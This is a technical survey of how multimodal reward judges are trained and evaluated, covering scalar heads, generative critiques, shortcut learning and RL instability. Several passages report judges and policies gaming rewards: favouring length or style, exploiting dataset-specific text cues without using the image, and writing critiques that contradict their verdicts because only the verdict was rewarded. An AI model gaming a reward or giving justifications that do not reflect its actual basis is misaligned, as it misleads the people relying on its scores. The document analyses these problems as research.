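This doesn't affect Best-of-N selection, which only compares answers to the same prompt, or GRPO, which subtracts the average score for each prompt's group of answers. It matters when developers filter training data with one cutoff for all prompts. Zang and colleagues found low scores on faulty examples, which suggests that scores are somewhat comparable across prompts, but the loss does not guarantee this.

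The constant can also matter when developers combine a scalar judge with another reward. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train a small VLM with a reward of 1 for answers that matched the reference and $\sigma(r)$ for all others. A wrong answer with a score of 2.1 earns 0.89. If the judge's scores were all 5 points higher, it would earn 0.999, almost as much as a correct answer. The combination still worked well in the paper's tests. Accuracy on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics questions with images, rose from 61.8% to 64.3%, compared with 63.1% for exact matching alone and 60.9% for the judge alone.

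Training the judge to predict absolute ratings would fix the level of the scores, but this requires ratings that are comparable across prompts. Zhang and colleagues tried adding a penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero, and the judge's accuracy generally fell as they increased the penalty. Even if accuracy had not fallen, the penalty would not have made scores comparable across prompts, because it centres every pair on zero, whether both answers are excellent or both are terrible.

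### Three scalar judges and their data

The table shows the published accuracy of three scalar judges, each with about 7 billion parameters. The Multimodal RewardBench figure for Skywork-VL Reward comes from Chen, Huang and colleagues. They list GPT-4o at 70.8% on the same benchmark, which is the plain average of its category scores. On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o scored 65.8% overall.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench, overall | VL-RewardBench, macro average | Multimodal RewardBench |
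|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward | 65.8 | 70.0 | 66.6 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 73.1 | 69.0 | 65.7 |
| BaseReward | 82.2 | 80.9 | 72.8 |

#### InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward

Zang and colleagues combined existing preference datasets with new pairs about documents, mathematics and videos. To make the new pairs, they took questions with known good answers and had their own VLM generate alternatives. GPT-4o picked out the alternatives that were worse than the known answer, while programs did the checking for mathematics and instruction following.

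The judge's best result is 84.7% on the general pairs of VL-RewardBench, where GPT-4o scored 49.1%. Zang and colleagues explain that generative judges often rate these pairs as ties, while a scalar judge nearly always gives the two responses different scores. But much of the lead may come from the judge's training data, which include preference pairs from VLFeedback and WildVision, the sources of the general pairs.

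Zang and colleagues also removed training pairs in which the chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one, so that the judge would not learn to reward length. When they trained a chat model against a judge built without this filter, the chat model's answers grew from 274 to 361 tokens on average. Its scores rose on all four benchmarks of open-ended answers, on one of them from 84.0 to 87.0. They attribute the gains to the length bias of the VLMs that grade these benchmarks, so they kept the filter and accepted the lower scores. If they are right, the judge had learned length as a shortcut and passed it on to the chat model, whose higher scores don't show that its answers improved.

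The judge was still sensitive to style after long chosen answers were removed. On RM-Bench, a text-only test, it was right 87.5% of the time when style favoured the better answer and 47.4% when style favoured the worse one. Reward models for text have the same problem. *SteerRM* (2026) lists length, politeness and formatting among the features they pick up, and notes that many of these models do little better than chance on pairs where style is misleading.

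#### Skywork-VL Reward

Wang and colleagues used about 190,000 pairs, 70% of them with images. They started from two multimodal datasets and one text-only dataset, and discarded pairs that GPT-4o considered equal or unclear, because the Bradley–Terry loss cannot represent a tie. They trained a preliminary judge on the remaining pairs. When this judge gave a chosen answer a low score, or scored the two answers almost equally, GPT-4o rewrote the chosen answer. Finally, they added about 50,000 human-labelled comparisons of reasoning in mathematics and science.

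The rewriting makes the pairs clearer, but it may create a new shortcut. GPT-4o wrote the new chosen answers, while the rejected answers stayed the same, so a judge could learn to recognise GPT-4o's style.

On VL-RewardBench, the finished judge got 80.0% of the hallucination pairs right, compared with 42.0% for the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL. On the reasoning pairs it scored 61.0%, slightly below the unmodified model's 63.0%. The training set includes RLAIF-V, which shares many pairs with the hallucination category, so the large gain is hard to interpret. On Multimodal RewardBench, whose pairs mostly come from other sources, the judge scored about 5 points below GPT-4o.

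#### BaseReward

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of the recipe one at a time, mostly on a set of about 200,000 pairs. The clearest gain from a design change came from adding a second layer to the reward head, with a nonlinear function (SiLU) between the two layers. This raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 71.2% to 76.5%. The size of the gain is uncertain. Heads with three, four and five layers scored 71.4%, 69.1% and 73.5%, and this irregular pattern suggests that results can vary by several points between training runs.

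They also tried to counter the preference for long answers by dividing each score by the logarithm of the answer's length, but this did not help. One possible reason is that the correction only works for positive scores, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not guarantee. A raw score of −4 becomes −0.87 for a 100-token answer and −0.67 for a 400-token one, so the longer answer scores higher.

The choice of data mattered more. When Zhang and colleagues trained a judge on RLAIF-V alone, it got 92.4% of the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench right but only 49.2% of the general preference pairs in Multimodal RewardBench, no better than guessing. A judge trained on another large dataset, MMPR, scored 95.5% and 49.8% on the same two sets of pairs. Both had learned to find a particular kind of error but not to tell which of two ordinary answers people prefer.

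Training pairs with images are not always the most useful data for a multimodal judge. Two text-only preference datasets produced judges that scored 71.4% on Multimodal RewardBench, while the best multimodal dataset reached 69.8%. Zhang and colleagues point to the large amount of safety and mathematics content in the text data. The judges still received images during the test, so the result does not show that they ignored the images. On VL-RewardBench, the text-trained judges did worse, scoring at most 65.6%, compared with 78.7% for the judge trained on MMPR.

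For the final model, Zhang and colleagues combined seven datasets with 2.8 million pairs in total. The model scored 82.2% on VL-RewardBench, but this figure does not match its category scores, and its training data again include RLAIF-V. Averaging the model's scores with those of a second judge built on an older Qwen model raised the result to 84.4%.

### Judging without the image

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, directly tested how much scalar judges depend on the text. They put a linear reward head on InternVL2-8B, an open VLM, and trained a separate judge on each of three preference datasets: VLFeedback (labelled by GPT-4V), POVID (which contains planted errors) and RLHF-V (in which people corrected the errors in a model's answers). They tested every judge on all three datasets, with no images shared between training and test sets. The table gives the accuracy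 in per cent.

| Training data | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The judges averaged 91.4% accuracy on new pairs from the dataset they were trained on (in distribution) and 68.1% on the other two datasets (out of distribution). The judge trained on POVID made no mistakes on its own test set but scored slightly below chance on RLHF-V.

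The amount of training data doesn't explain the drop. VLFeedback has by far the most questions, about 79,000, and the judge trained on it transferred best, averaging 79.3% on the other two datasets. But a judge trained on only 3,000 of those questions still averaged 78.8%.

When the researchers then removed the images from both training and testing, average in-distribution accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. The text alone is therefore enough to predict most of the labels in these datasets. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points when they removed the images only from training. It fell by 2.8 points when they removed them only from testing, so even judges trained with images gave nearly as many correct verdicts without them. The judges trained without images did poorly on the other datasets, which shows that what they had learned from the text was largely specific to one dataset.

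A text pattern that predicts the label in one dataset can predict the wrong label in another. For example, the chosen answer is longer in 31.5% of POVID pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs. A judge that always picked the shorter answer would be right in roughly two thirds of POVID pairs but only one third of RLHF-V pairs. This may partly explain why the POVID judge did so badly on RLHF-V. But length can't be the main shortcut, because the text-only judges lost little accuracy when Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets.

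#### The shortcut in POVID

Li, Wen and colleagues found a subtler pattern in POVID. Inserting an error into a correct answer often adds a descriptive detail that is not needed to answer the question. For the question "What colour is the bench?", the chosen answer might be "The bench is green" and the rejected one "The bench is red and has a dog beside it". A judge can get this pair right by marking down the unnecessary detail, without checking the colour or whether there is a dog.

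The same rule fails if the correct answer mentions a tree beside the green bench and the wrong answer says only that the bench is red. In a test of this kind, the researchers slightly edited both answers in a POVID pair, and neither the normal judge nor the text-only judge scored the correct answer higher. This is a single constructed case, but it is consistent with the judge's perfect score on its own dataset and its failure elsewhere.

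#### How much the shortcuts matter

To measure the effect on new data, Li, Wen and colleagues compared each judge with a text-only judge trained on the same dataset from the same starting weights. They split each out-of-distribution test set into the pairs that the text-only judge got right and those it got wrong, and measured the normal judge's accuracy on each part. They call the difference shortcut-failure degradation:

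$$\text{SFD} = \text{Acc}(\text{text-only judge right}) - \text{Acc}(\text{text-only judge wrong})$$

For example, if the normal judge is right on 88% of the first group and 48% of the second, the degradation is 40 points. Across the six combinations of training and test data, the degradation ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5.

Shortcuts may not explain all of this gap. Some pairs are harder than others, and a wrong label counts as an error for both judges. Good writing or sound logic can also be a legitimate reason to prefer an answer. A baseline, such as the same gap computed with an unrelated judge, would make the measure more informative. Still, the gap averages nearly 40 points and little was lost when the images were removed, which strongly suggests that these judges relied heavily on the text.

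Li, Wen and colleagues suggest that judges learn text patterns first because they are easier to extract than visual details. Dividing the images into more parts gave the model finer detail and somewhat improved accuracy out of distribution, but going from 6 to 12 parts barely reduced the degradation. Larger models did better overall, but judges trained on POVID did poorly on RLHF-V at every size from 2 to 8 billion parameters.

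### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

If text patterns make some pairs too easy, one remedy is to make those pairs count for less. Li, Wen and colleagues train two copies of the judge at the same time, one with images and one without. For each pair, they compute the Bradley–Terry loss of both copies, $\mathcal{L}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$, and multiply the loss of the copy with images by

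$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}$$

Suppose the copy with images gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.69 in each of two pairs, so its loss on each is 0.37. If the text-only copy gives the chosen answer in the first pair a probability of 0.95, its loss is 0.05 and the pair gets a weight of 0.12. If it gives the chosen answer in the second pair a probability of 0.20, its loss is 1.61 and the weight is 0.81. The second pair counts nearly seven times as much as the first. After training, the researchers discard the text-only copy, so the finished judge is as fast as an ordinary one.

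This raised average out-of-distribution accuracy from 68.1% to 78.5%, while in-distribution accuracy fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%. Shortcut-failure degradation fell in all six combinations. The method also helped smaller models, with gains of 6.4 points for a 2-billion-parameter model and 6.8 points for a 4-billion-parameter model.

Reweighting also made the judges more useful for selecting answers. Li, Wen and colleagues had InternVL2-8B generate 64 answers to each question in three benchmarks, let each judge pick one, and had GPT-4o grade the result. On MM-Vet, a test of several visual skills, the model scored 43.4 without selection, 39.9 with the ordinary RLHF-V judge and 44.5 with the reweighted one. On LLaVA-Bench, a test of open-ended questions, the ordinary POVID judge lowered the score from 73.3 to 69.6, while the reweighted one raised it to 73.8. In both cases, most of the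 gain from reweighting only made up for what the ordinary judge had lost. The ordinary VLFeedback judge already helped, with a score of 80.5 on LLaVA-Bench, and reweighting raised this to 84.7.

The method shares a weakness with Li and colleagues' filter for VL-RewardBench. The text-only copy fails on pairs that need the image, but it also tends to fail on pairs with wrong labels, so the method gives both kinds more weight relative to the easy pairs. It should therefore work best on data with few labelling errors.

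Better data may help as much as reweighting. The ordinary judge trained on 3,000 VLFeedback questions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, about the same as the reweighted judges' average across all three sources. VLFeedback's chosen and rejected answers differ in more varied ways than POVID's, which probably leaves fewer simple patterns for a judge to exploit.

It is less clear how far the findings apply to judges such as Skywork-VL Reward and BaseReward, which are trained on mixtures of datasets. Li, Wen and colleagues trained on one dataset at a time. In a mixture, some shortcuts may cancel out, as the length patterns of POVID and RLHF-V would, but patterns that the datasets share would remain. Liu and colleagues also conclude, in a survey of reward models for reasoning, that scalar models often struggle with unfamiliar subjects, difficulty levels and answer formats, so the general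 problem is not limited to these three datasets.

### What a single score leaves out

The main practical advantage of a scalar head is speed, since it needs only one pass per answer. Chen, Huang and colleagues measured how long models took to judge all of VL-RewardBench on one GPU. Skywork-VL Reward took 0.22 hours and InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward took 0.27, while three generative judges of the same size took between 0.40 and 0.52.

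The advantage is larger in reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues replaced BaseReward with R1-Reward, a generative judge that compares answers in pairs. R1-Reward had to compare all 56 ordered pairs of the eight answers to each prompt, and much of the training time was spent waiting for its judgments.

The drawback is that the score comes without a reason. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two answers to a geometry problem both find the correct area of a sector, π/4, but Skywork-VL Reward gave one 5.86 and the other −15.5. The researchers, not the model, explain that the second answer rambles and repeats the word "wait". The first answer also rambles and uses "wait" several times, so it is hard to tell from the text why the scores are more than 21 points apart. A developer who saw only the two scores could easily think the second answer was wrong.

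Chen, Huang and colleagues tried to keep the speed while making the score easier to interpret. Their judge has a fixed list of 21 criteria, such as object counting, object location and geometry. It selects the three most relevant to the question, scores the answer on each and combines the scores, all in a single pass. Trained on the same 200,000 pairs, a version with one overall score reached 64.6% on VL-RewardBench and the full version reached 70.8%. More than half of the gain came from the new structure, before the researchers added separate labels for each criterion. The criteria narrow down the kind of fault but not its place in the answer, so a low score for object location in a long description could refer to any object mentioned.

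## Judges that write a critique before the verdict

A generative judge can write a critique before it gives its verdict. Language models produce each word from the words before it, so the critique can influence the verdict. Developers have trained such judges on written examples and with reinforcement learning, and both methods have raised benchmark scores considerably. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the critiques.

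### From prompt to parsed verdict

*MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) includes the full prompt for a judge built on InternVL3.5-8B, an open VLM, and one of the judge's verdicts. Under the prompt, the judge must choose one of two answers, with no ties, and must not favour an answer for its position or length. It must name the type of task, describe the image, comment on each answer, compare them and draw a conclusion. It then writes A or B between two tags so that a program can extract the letter.

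In the example, the photo shows a brick building on a street, and the question is what protects the building from the people outside. Both answers name a barrier or fence. Answer A adds that the barrier may be there because of construction work, while answer B mentions a large crowd and calls the building historic. The judge's comments mention speculation in both answers, but its comparison counts only B's speculation as a fault. The judge picks A, partly because the image supposedly does not show that the building is historic, even though its own earlier description of the image calls the building historic.

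The critique contradicts itself on one of the points that decided the choice, but the paper presents it as an example of the judge's ability to tell similar answers apart. A program that extracts only the letter would record this as a normal verdict.

Extracting the verdict can also fail. Some outputs contain no verdict, for example when the judge repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. Evaluators must then count the pair as an error, guess or leave it out. Leaving it out inflates the judge's measured accuracy if the missing verdicts are mostly on hard pairs. A critique can also favour one answer while the final letter names the other. A pointwise judge may give both answers the same score, which leaves no preference to record. A prompt that forbids ties avoids this, but it forces a choice even when the answers are equally good.

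### Supervised training on written verdicts

In *LLaVA-Critic*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of the open VLM LLaVA-OneVision, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, on 113,000 example verdicts about 46,000 images. In about 73,000 of these, GPT-4o scored a single answer and justified the score, following grading instructions from seven existing benchmarks. The other 40,000 compare two answers. The verdicts in these comparisons came from GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback and from human preferences or corrections in two other datasets, and GPT-4o only added the reasons. Xiong and colleagues included 5,000 pairs with equal ratings to teach the judge to declare ties.

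The model learns to reproduce the verdict and the reason word by word, without a separate reward head. One training example has two descriptions of the same small train, one giving it six cars and the other four red cars. The target text first states that the second description is better, then explains that the train has four cars.

In all the pairwise examples, the judge gives its verdict before its reason, so the reason justifies the choice but can't influence it. In the pointwise examples, the order depends on the grading instructions. For instance, the judge's comments on the train description come before its final score of 85.

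Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's correlation with GPT-4o's scores from 0.36 to 0.73. GPT-4o also produced the training scores, so this partly measures how well the model imitates GPT-4o. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, which has human labels, the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.31. On human-labelled pairs without ties, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 55.0% to 68.9%, while the larger model's was already 70.1% and rose only to 71.5%.

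On VL-RewardBench, Li and colleagues found that training raised the smaller model's accuracy by 14.7 points, to 52.9%, when it scored answers separately, and by 9.2 points, to 47.4%, when it compared them. They counted only the pairs whose separate scores they could extract. Separate scoring did 9.1 points better on hallucinations, while pairwise comparison did better on reasoning.

These gains warrant some caution because VLFeedback and RLHF-V supplied both training data for the judge and pairs for the benchmark. A version of LLaVA-OneVision was also one of the models used to filter the benchmark for pairs that pairwise judges get wrong, so some of the larger gain may come from scoring each answer separately rather than from the training.

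Xiong and colleagues also used the judge to label data for DPO. The judge compared five answers to each prompt in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and the best and worst answers became a training pair. After three rounds, LLaVA-OneVision-7B had improved from 90.7 to 100.3 on LLaVA-in-the-Wild, a benchmark of everyday questions about images. But the model reached 98.6 when the judge was a LLaVA-OneVision that had not been trained to judge, so that training added only 1.7 points.

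### A critique that feeds a scalar head

The judge in *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) writes a critique of a single answer, and a scalar head then computes a score from the question, the answer and the critique. People can read the critique, and the numerical score is easy to use in training.

More than 50 annotators spent two months rating answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. They also ranked the answers, which produced more than 120,000 preference pairs, and wrote down their reasons. The reasons were accurate but short, and training on them directly did not help much. GPT-4o therefore expanded them, with instructions not to add speculation.

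The judge learns to write these expanded critiques by ordinary word prediction. The scalar head learns from a Bradley–Terry loss that includes the critiques:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x, y_w, c_w) - r(x, y_l, c_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question with its image, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected answers, and $c_w$ and $c_l$ are their critiques.

During training, $c_w$ and $c_l$ are reference critiques based on the annotators' reasons, so the judge's early mistakes don't affect the scoring. After training, the scalar head gets only the judge's own critiques. A reference critique of a bad answer usually points out its fault, so the head can learn to give criticized answers low scores without using the image much. If the judge later praises an answer for describing an inscription that isn't in the image, the score will probably be too high.

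### Reinforcement learning on verdicts

Supervised training requires someone to write the critiques, but reinforcement learning needs only the label of each pair. The judge writes several critiques and verdicts for the same pair, and a program rewards the outputs whose verdict matches the label.

GRPO compares each output with the others in its group. If output $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

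$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the judge produces four verdicts and three are right, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right verdict has an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. Training makes all the words in the three outputs with right verdicts more likely, including their critiques, and the words in the other output less likely. If only one verdict is right, it gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the pair provides no training signal.

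To keep the steps small, the algorithm maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the output's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. (In practice, the ratio is usually computed for each token.) With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good output brings no further benefit once its probability has risen by 20%. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

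The reward depends on the verdict, not on whether the critique is true. With two options, a judge that guesses is right half the time, so half of its unfounded critiques earn the full reward. Over many pairs, training should still favor critiques that find real errors because they lead to the right verdict more often, but rewarding the verdict is a weak way to teach accurate criticism.

In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the 40,000 pairwise examples from LLaVA-Critic, after deleting the reasons that GPT-4o had written. The judge could declare a tie. Matching the label counted for 90% of the reward and using the right format for 10%. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 50.7% to 61.5%. Asking the model to reason first, without this training, gave 52.1%, so most of the gain came from the training.

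The trained judge also became better at answering questions. It scored 74.0% on MathVista, compared with 69.6% for the untrained model when it also reasoned before answering. But training models to solve visual problems did not make them better judges. Other developers had trained four such models from the same base, and all four had lower average scores than the base model across VL-RewardBench and a second test of judging. One scored only 29.3% on VL-RewardBench, so far below chance that formatting failures may be partly responsible.

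### R1-Reward and unstable training

Training a judge with reinforcement learning can also fail. In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write critiques for 200,000 preference pairs and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning on the harder pairs, where GPT-4o had needed more than one attempt or had failed three times. With Reinforce++, a standard algorithm, training collapsed after about 150 steps, and the judge produced garbled text up to the length limit.

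One cause was that Reinforce++ calculates each output's advantage by comparing it with the whole batch, not just with other outputs for the same pair. If only one of $N$ verdicts is wrong, its advantage is $-\sqrt{N-1}$. In a batch of 256 this is about −16, so a single mistake can dominate the update. In a GRPO group of eight it would be only about −2.6.

The other cause was the loss. The clipping in the formula above limits how much a good output can gain, but not the loss for a bad output that has become much more likely. In the paper's example, a token's log-probability rises from −10 to −0.1, so the ratio is about 20,000. With an advantage of −1, the loss is also about 20,000.

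Zhang, Lu and colleagues limited the ratio to 1,000 and set any advantage beyond ±3 to zero. In their tests, removing either change lowered accuracy on VL-RewardBench by about 4 points. However, if rewards are only 0 or 1 and fewer than 10% of the verdicts in a batch are wrong, every wrong verdict has an advantage below −3, which the second change sets to zero. A judge that is right more than 90% of the time would then no longer be penalised for its remaining mistakes.

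They also found critiques that favoured one answer while the verdict named the other. The reward had encouraged this whenever the verdict happened to be right. They added a second VLM to check whether the critique and the verdict agreed, and changed the reward to

$$\text{result} \times (1 + 0.5 \times \text{consistency}) + 0.5 \times \text{format}$$

where each term is 0 or 1. A correctly formatted output earns 2 if the verdict is right and matches the critique, 1.5 if it is right but contradicts the critique, and 0.5 if it is wrong. The check doesn't establish whether the critique is true. The verdict on the brick building would pass, because its comparison favours A and its final letter is A.

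Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared designs by training several judges from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 200,000 pairs. The table shows each judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench in per cent. The last column is the mean of the three category scores, because the overall accuracies in the paper don't match them.

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 56.7 | 56.0 | 48.7 | 53.8 |
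| Critique feeding a scalar head | 61.0 | 62.3 | 59.3 | 60.9 |
| Written verdict, supervised training only | 59.9 | 72.3 | 60.0 | 64.1 |
| Written verdict, with reinforcement learning | 63.8 | 85.7 | 64.8 | 71.4 |

These results are weaker evidence for written critiques than they first appear, because the judges in the last two rows compare both answers directly, while the other two score each answer alone. The scalar baseline also looks weak, because Skywork-VL Reward, a scalar judge with the same base model and a similar amount of data, has a macro average of 69.0%.

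The test may also have favoured the pairwise judges. *DT2IT-MRM* reported that R1-Reward's developers always placed the chosen answer first. If they used the same order for this table, a preference for the first answer would have raised the scores in the last two rows but not the first two.

### UnifiedReward-Think and verdicts without the critique

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, tested more directly whether a judge needs to write down its reasoning. They trained UnifiedReward-Think in three stages, starting from UnifiedReward, which judges text answers and generated images and videos.

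The researchers first taught the judge the format using 5,000 GPT-4o critiques of generated images. The judge then wrote critiques for a much larger mix of tasks, and they fine-tuned it on the critiques that ended in the correct verdict (rejection sampling). Finally, they applied GRPO to the pairs it had judged incorrectly, with eight outputs per pair.

The macro average on VL-RewardBench was 66.6% at the start, 66.0% after the first stage, 69.3% after the second and 72.3% after the third. Nearly all of the improvement came from the hallucination pairs, where accuracy rose from 58.1% to 72.7%. The other two categories improved by less than 2 points each.

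The researchers conclude that written reasoning is essential, because the original judge reached only 67.4% when they applied GRPO without it. But this version also skipped the first two training stages, so less training may explain part of its lower score.

The finished judge scored 71.3% when it gave its verdict without a critique, only 1 point less than with one, so it kept most of what it had learned by writing critiques. Skipping the critique is useful in reinforcement learning, where a judge has to process many answers quickly. The result also means that a critique may not be the real basis for the verdict, since the judge can usually reach the right verdict without it.

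The training data contained no ties, so the paper does not report accuracy with ties for the version that writes critiques. A developer who needs a judge to recognise equally good answers would have to train it differently.

### Scalar and generative judges on the same data

*MSRL*, published in March 2026, has the cleanest comparison of the two output forms. For its baselines, Wang, Huo and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative judge from the same VLM on the same multimodal preference data, at two model sizes. The first four columns of numbers show accuracy on VL-RewardBench in per cent. The last column shows the paper's average for Multimodal RewardBench, which groups the categories differently from the averages given earlier.

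| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Macro average | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, 8B | 54.8 | 75.6 | 62.4 | 64.3 | 74.9 |
| Generative, 8B | 57.2 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 66.6 | 76.2 |
| Scalar, 4B | 54.4 | 66.8 | 62.4 | 61.2 | 71.2 |
| Generative, 4B | 56.6 | 65.4 | 59.4 | 60.5 | 69.3 |

Neither the generative judge nor the scalar judge has a clear advantage. The generative judge is slightly better on both benchmarks at 8 billion parameters, but the scalar judge is slightly better on both at 4 billion. The largest gap on VL-RewardBench is 5.8 points, between the 8-billion-parameter models on reasoning, which is about 18 of 318 pairs. On four other tests with videos and generated images, the generative judge averaged 74.3% against the scalar judge's 73.4% at the larger size, and 70.1% against 72.7% at the smaller size.

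The preference data contained only labels, so these generative baselines did not learn to write critiques. The comparison therefore shows that giving the verdict as a word instead of a number makes little difference by itself, but not whether critiques help.

#### Learning to judge from text first

The judge that MSRL is named after does write critiques, and it learned most of its skill from text. Labelled pairs with images are scarce, while text-only pairs are plentiful, so Wang, Huo and colleagues moved from one to the other in stages:

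1. The judge learns the format from 40,000 text comparisons with written reasons. It then trains with GRPO on 400,000 more, using only their labels. The vision encoder stays unchanged.
2. GPT-5 writes captions to replace the images and videos in about 20,000 multimodal pairs, and the judge trains on these with GRPO. It also earns a small reward for naming the type of task. For each pair, it then writes several critiques from the caption, and the researchers keep the most confident one that agrees with the majority verdict. The judge learns to produce the caption and this critique from the image itself.
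3. The judge trains with GRPO on about 20,000 pairs with the original images and videos.

The 8-billion-parameter judge reached a macro average of 75.9% on VL-RewardBench, 9.3 points above the generative baseline. Its score fell to 68.8% without the text stage and to 72.6% without the final round of multimodal training, so the final round added less than the text stage.

The judge also scores 11.6 points higher than the scalar baseline, but this gap doesn't measure the value of critiques either, because the scalar judge did not train on the 440,000 text comparisons. *BaseReward* found that text preferences can produce good scalar judges too. A fair test would train both judges on the same text and image data and let only one write critiques.

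### More computation per verdict

A generative judge can also use more computation on each pair by giving several verdicts and taking the majority. In the original VL-RewardBench tests, this slightly improved GPT-4o's accuracy but lowered the accuracy of several open models that were usually wrong.

Voting helped later trained judges, which are usually right. Taking 16 votes, which requires 16 times the computation, raised the 8-billion-parameter MSRL judge's score only slightly, from 75.9% to 77.5% on VL-RewardBench and from 80.5% to 81.3% on Multimodal RewardBench. R1-Reward gained more from 15 votes. Its macro average on VL-RewardBench rose from 71.4% to 76.4%, mostly because it improved on reasoning pairs, but it gained only 1.1 points on Multimodal RewardBench.

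Zhang, Lu and colleagues also found that at least one of R1-Reward's 15 verdicts was right for close to 100% of pairs, and they took this as a sign that the judge could potentially classify every pair correctly. This result is almost no evidence of ability, because there are only two options and a judge that tossed a coin 15 times would include the right answer in more than 99.99% of cases.

Longer critiques are not necessarily better. R1-Reward's accuracy improved during reinforcement learning while its outputs became about 15% shorter than its base model's.

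### Training without human preference labels

Most of these judges depend on preferences from people or from stronger models such as GPT-4o. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, tried to train a judge entirely on its own output. They started from Llama-3.2-11B and about 100,000 prompts with images.

For open-ended questions, the model writes two descriptions of an image and adds errors to one of them. In one example, a busy downtown with skyscrapers becomes a quiet suburb with colonial buildings. The original description counts as the better answer. For short-answer questions, the model answers each question 16 times. The most common answer counts as better if it appears at least five times, and a different answer counts as worse.

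The model then judges each pair in both orders and writes a critique each time. Lin and colleagues keep only the pairs it judges correctly in both orders and fine-tune the model on those critiques. The fine-tuned model repeats the process. The share of data that passed this filter rose from 19% at the start to 43% by the fourth round.

Over four rounds, the macro average on VL-RewardBench went from 38.3% to 45.2%, 52.1%, 48.8% and then 53.8%. (The paper's abstract gives the final figure as 51%.) The score on Multimodal RewardBench rose only from 49.9% to 53.9%. Lin and colleagues stopped training when the benchmark scores levelled off, so they used the same benchmarks to decide when to stop and to measure the result.

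The improvement was also uneven. Accuracy on the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench rose from 30.4% to 51.4%, but some of those pairs contain planted errors like the ones in the training data. On Multimodal RewardBench, accuracy at judging correctness rose from 54% to 64% on prompts from one source but fell from 58% to 52% on image captions from another. Accuracy on safety barely changed, from 31.7% to 32.9%, because the method generated no biased or harmful answers to train on.

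Four rounds of training improved Llama-3.2-11B's pairwise verdicts on VL-RewardBench much less than simply having the untrained model score the two answers separately. With separate scoring, the untrained model reached 76.6% overall.

Lin and colleagues also tried using the known correct answers to short questions instead of the majority answers. The majority answers produced better judges, even though some were wrong. One reason is that more majority-answer pairs passed the filter. When the researchers reduced the two sets to the same size, the advantage shrank but did not disappear.

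A correct verdict doesn't seem to guarantee a sound critique. In one case, the judge chose the right answer because of its style and missed a transcription error in the other answer. This weakness of training on verdicts affects both methods, so it doesn't explain why majority answers worked better.

The critiques themselves seemed to improve. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, the later critique was better in 11 and the earlier one in 2. This is encouraging, but 20 examples are too few to show how often a right verdict still rests on a bad reason.

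## When the wording of an answer outweighs the image

Scalar judges can get most pairs right on familiar data without the image. Many generative judges describe the image before they choose, but two studies from 2026 found that they still often prefer a wrong answer because of how it is written, even when the same model can read the image correctly. Each study also proposes a remedy.

### How much accuracy the image adds

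Zou and colleagues ran judges on the same pairs with and without the image. They define the image reliance score (IRS) as the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{IRS} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with image}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without image}}$$

The table shows accuracy in per cent on the pairwise part of MLLM-as-a-Judge and on VL-RewardBench. Zou and colleagues first corrected labels that they considered wrong, so the figures are not comparable with the original benchmark scores.

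| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, without image | With | IRS | VL-RewardBench, without image | With | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.46 | 66.45 | 0.99 | 57.92 | 61.12 | 3.20 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64.94 | 66.92 | 1.98 | 53.71 | 56.25 | 2.54 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 62.46 | 65.28 | 2.82 | 55.44 | 59.46 | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.32 | 56.21 | 2.89 | 42.63 | 44.76 | 2.13 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.96 | 58.95 | −1.01 | 46.31 | 48.83 | 2.52 |
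| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.48 | 65.35 | −0.13 | 54.13 | 56.01 | 1.88 |

The image added less than 3 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and less than 5 on VL-RewardBench. Two of the open models did slightly better on MLLM-as-a-Judge without the image.

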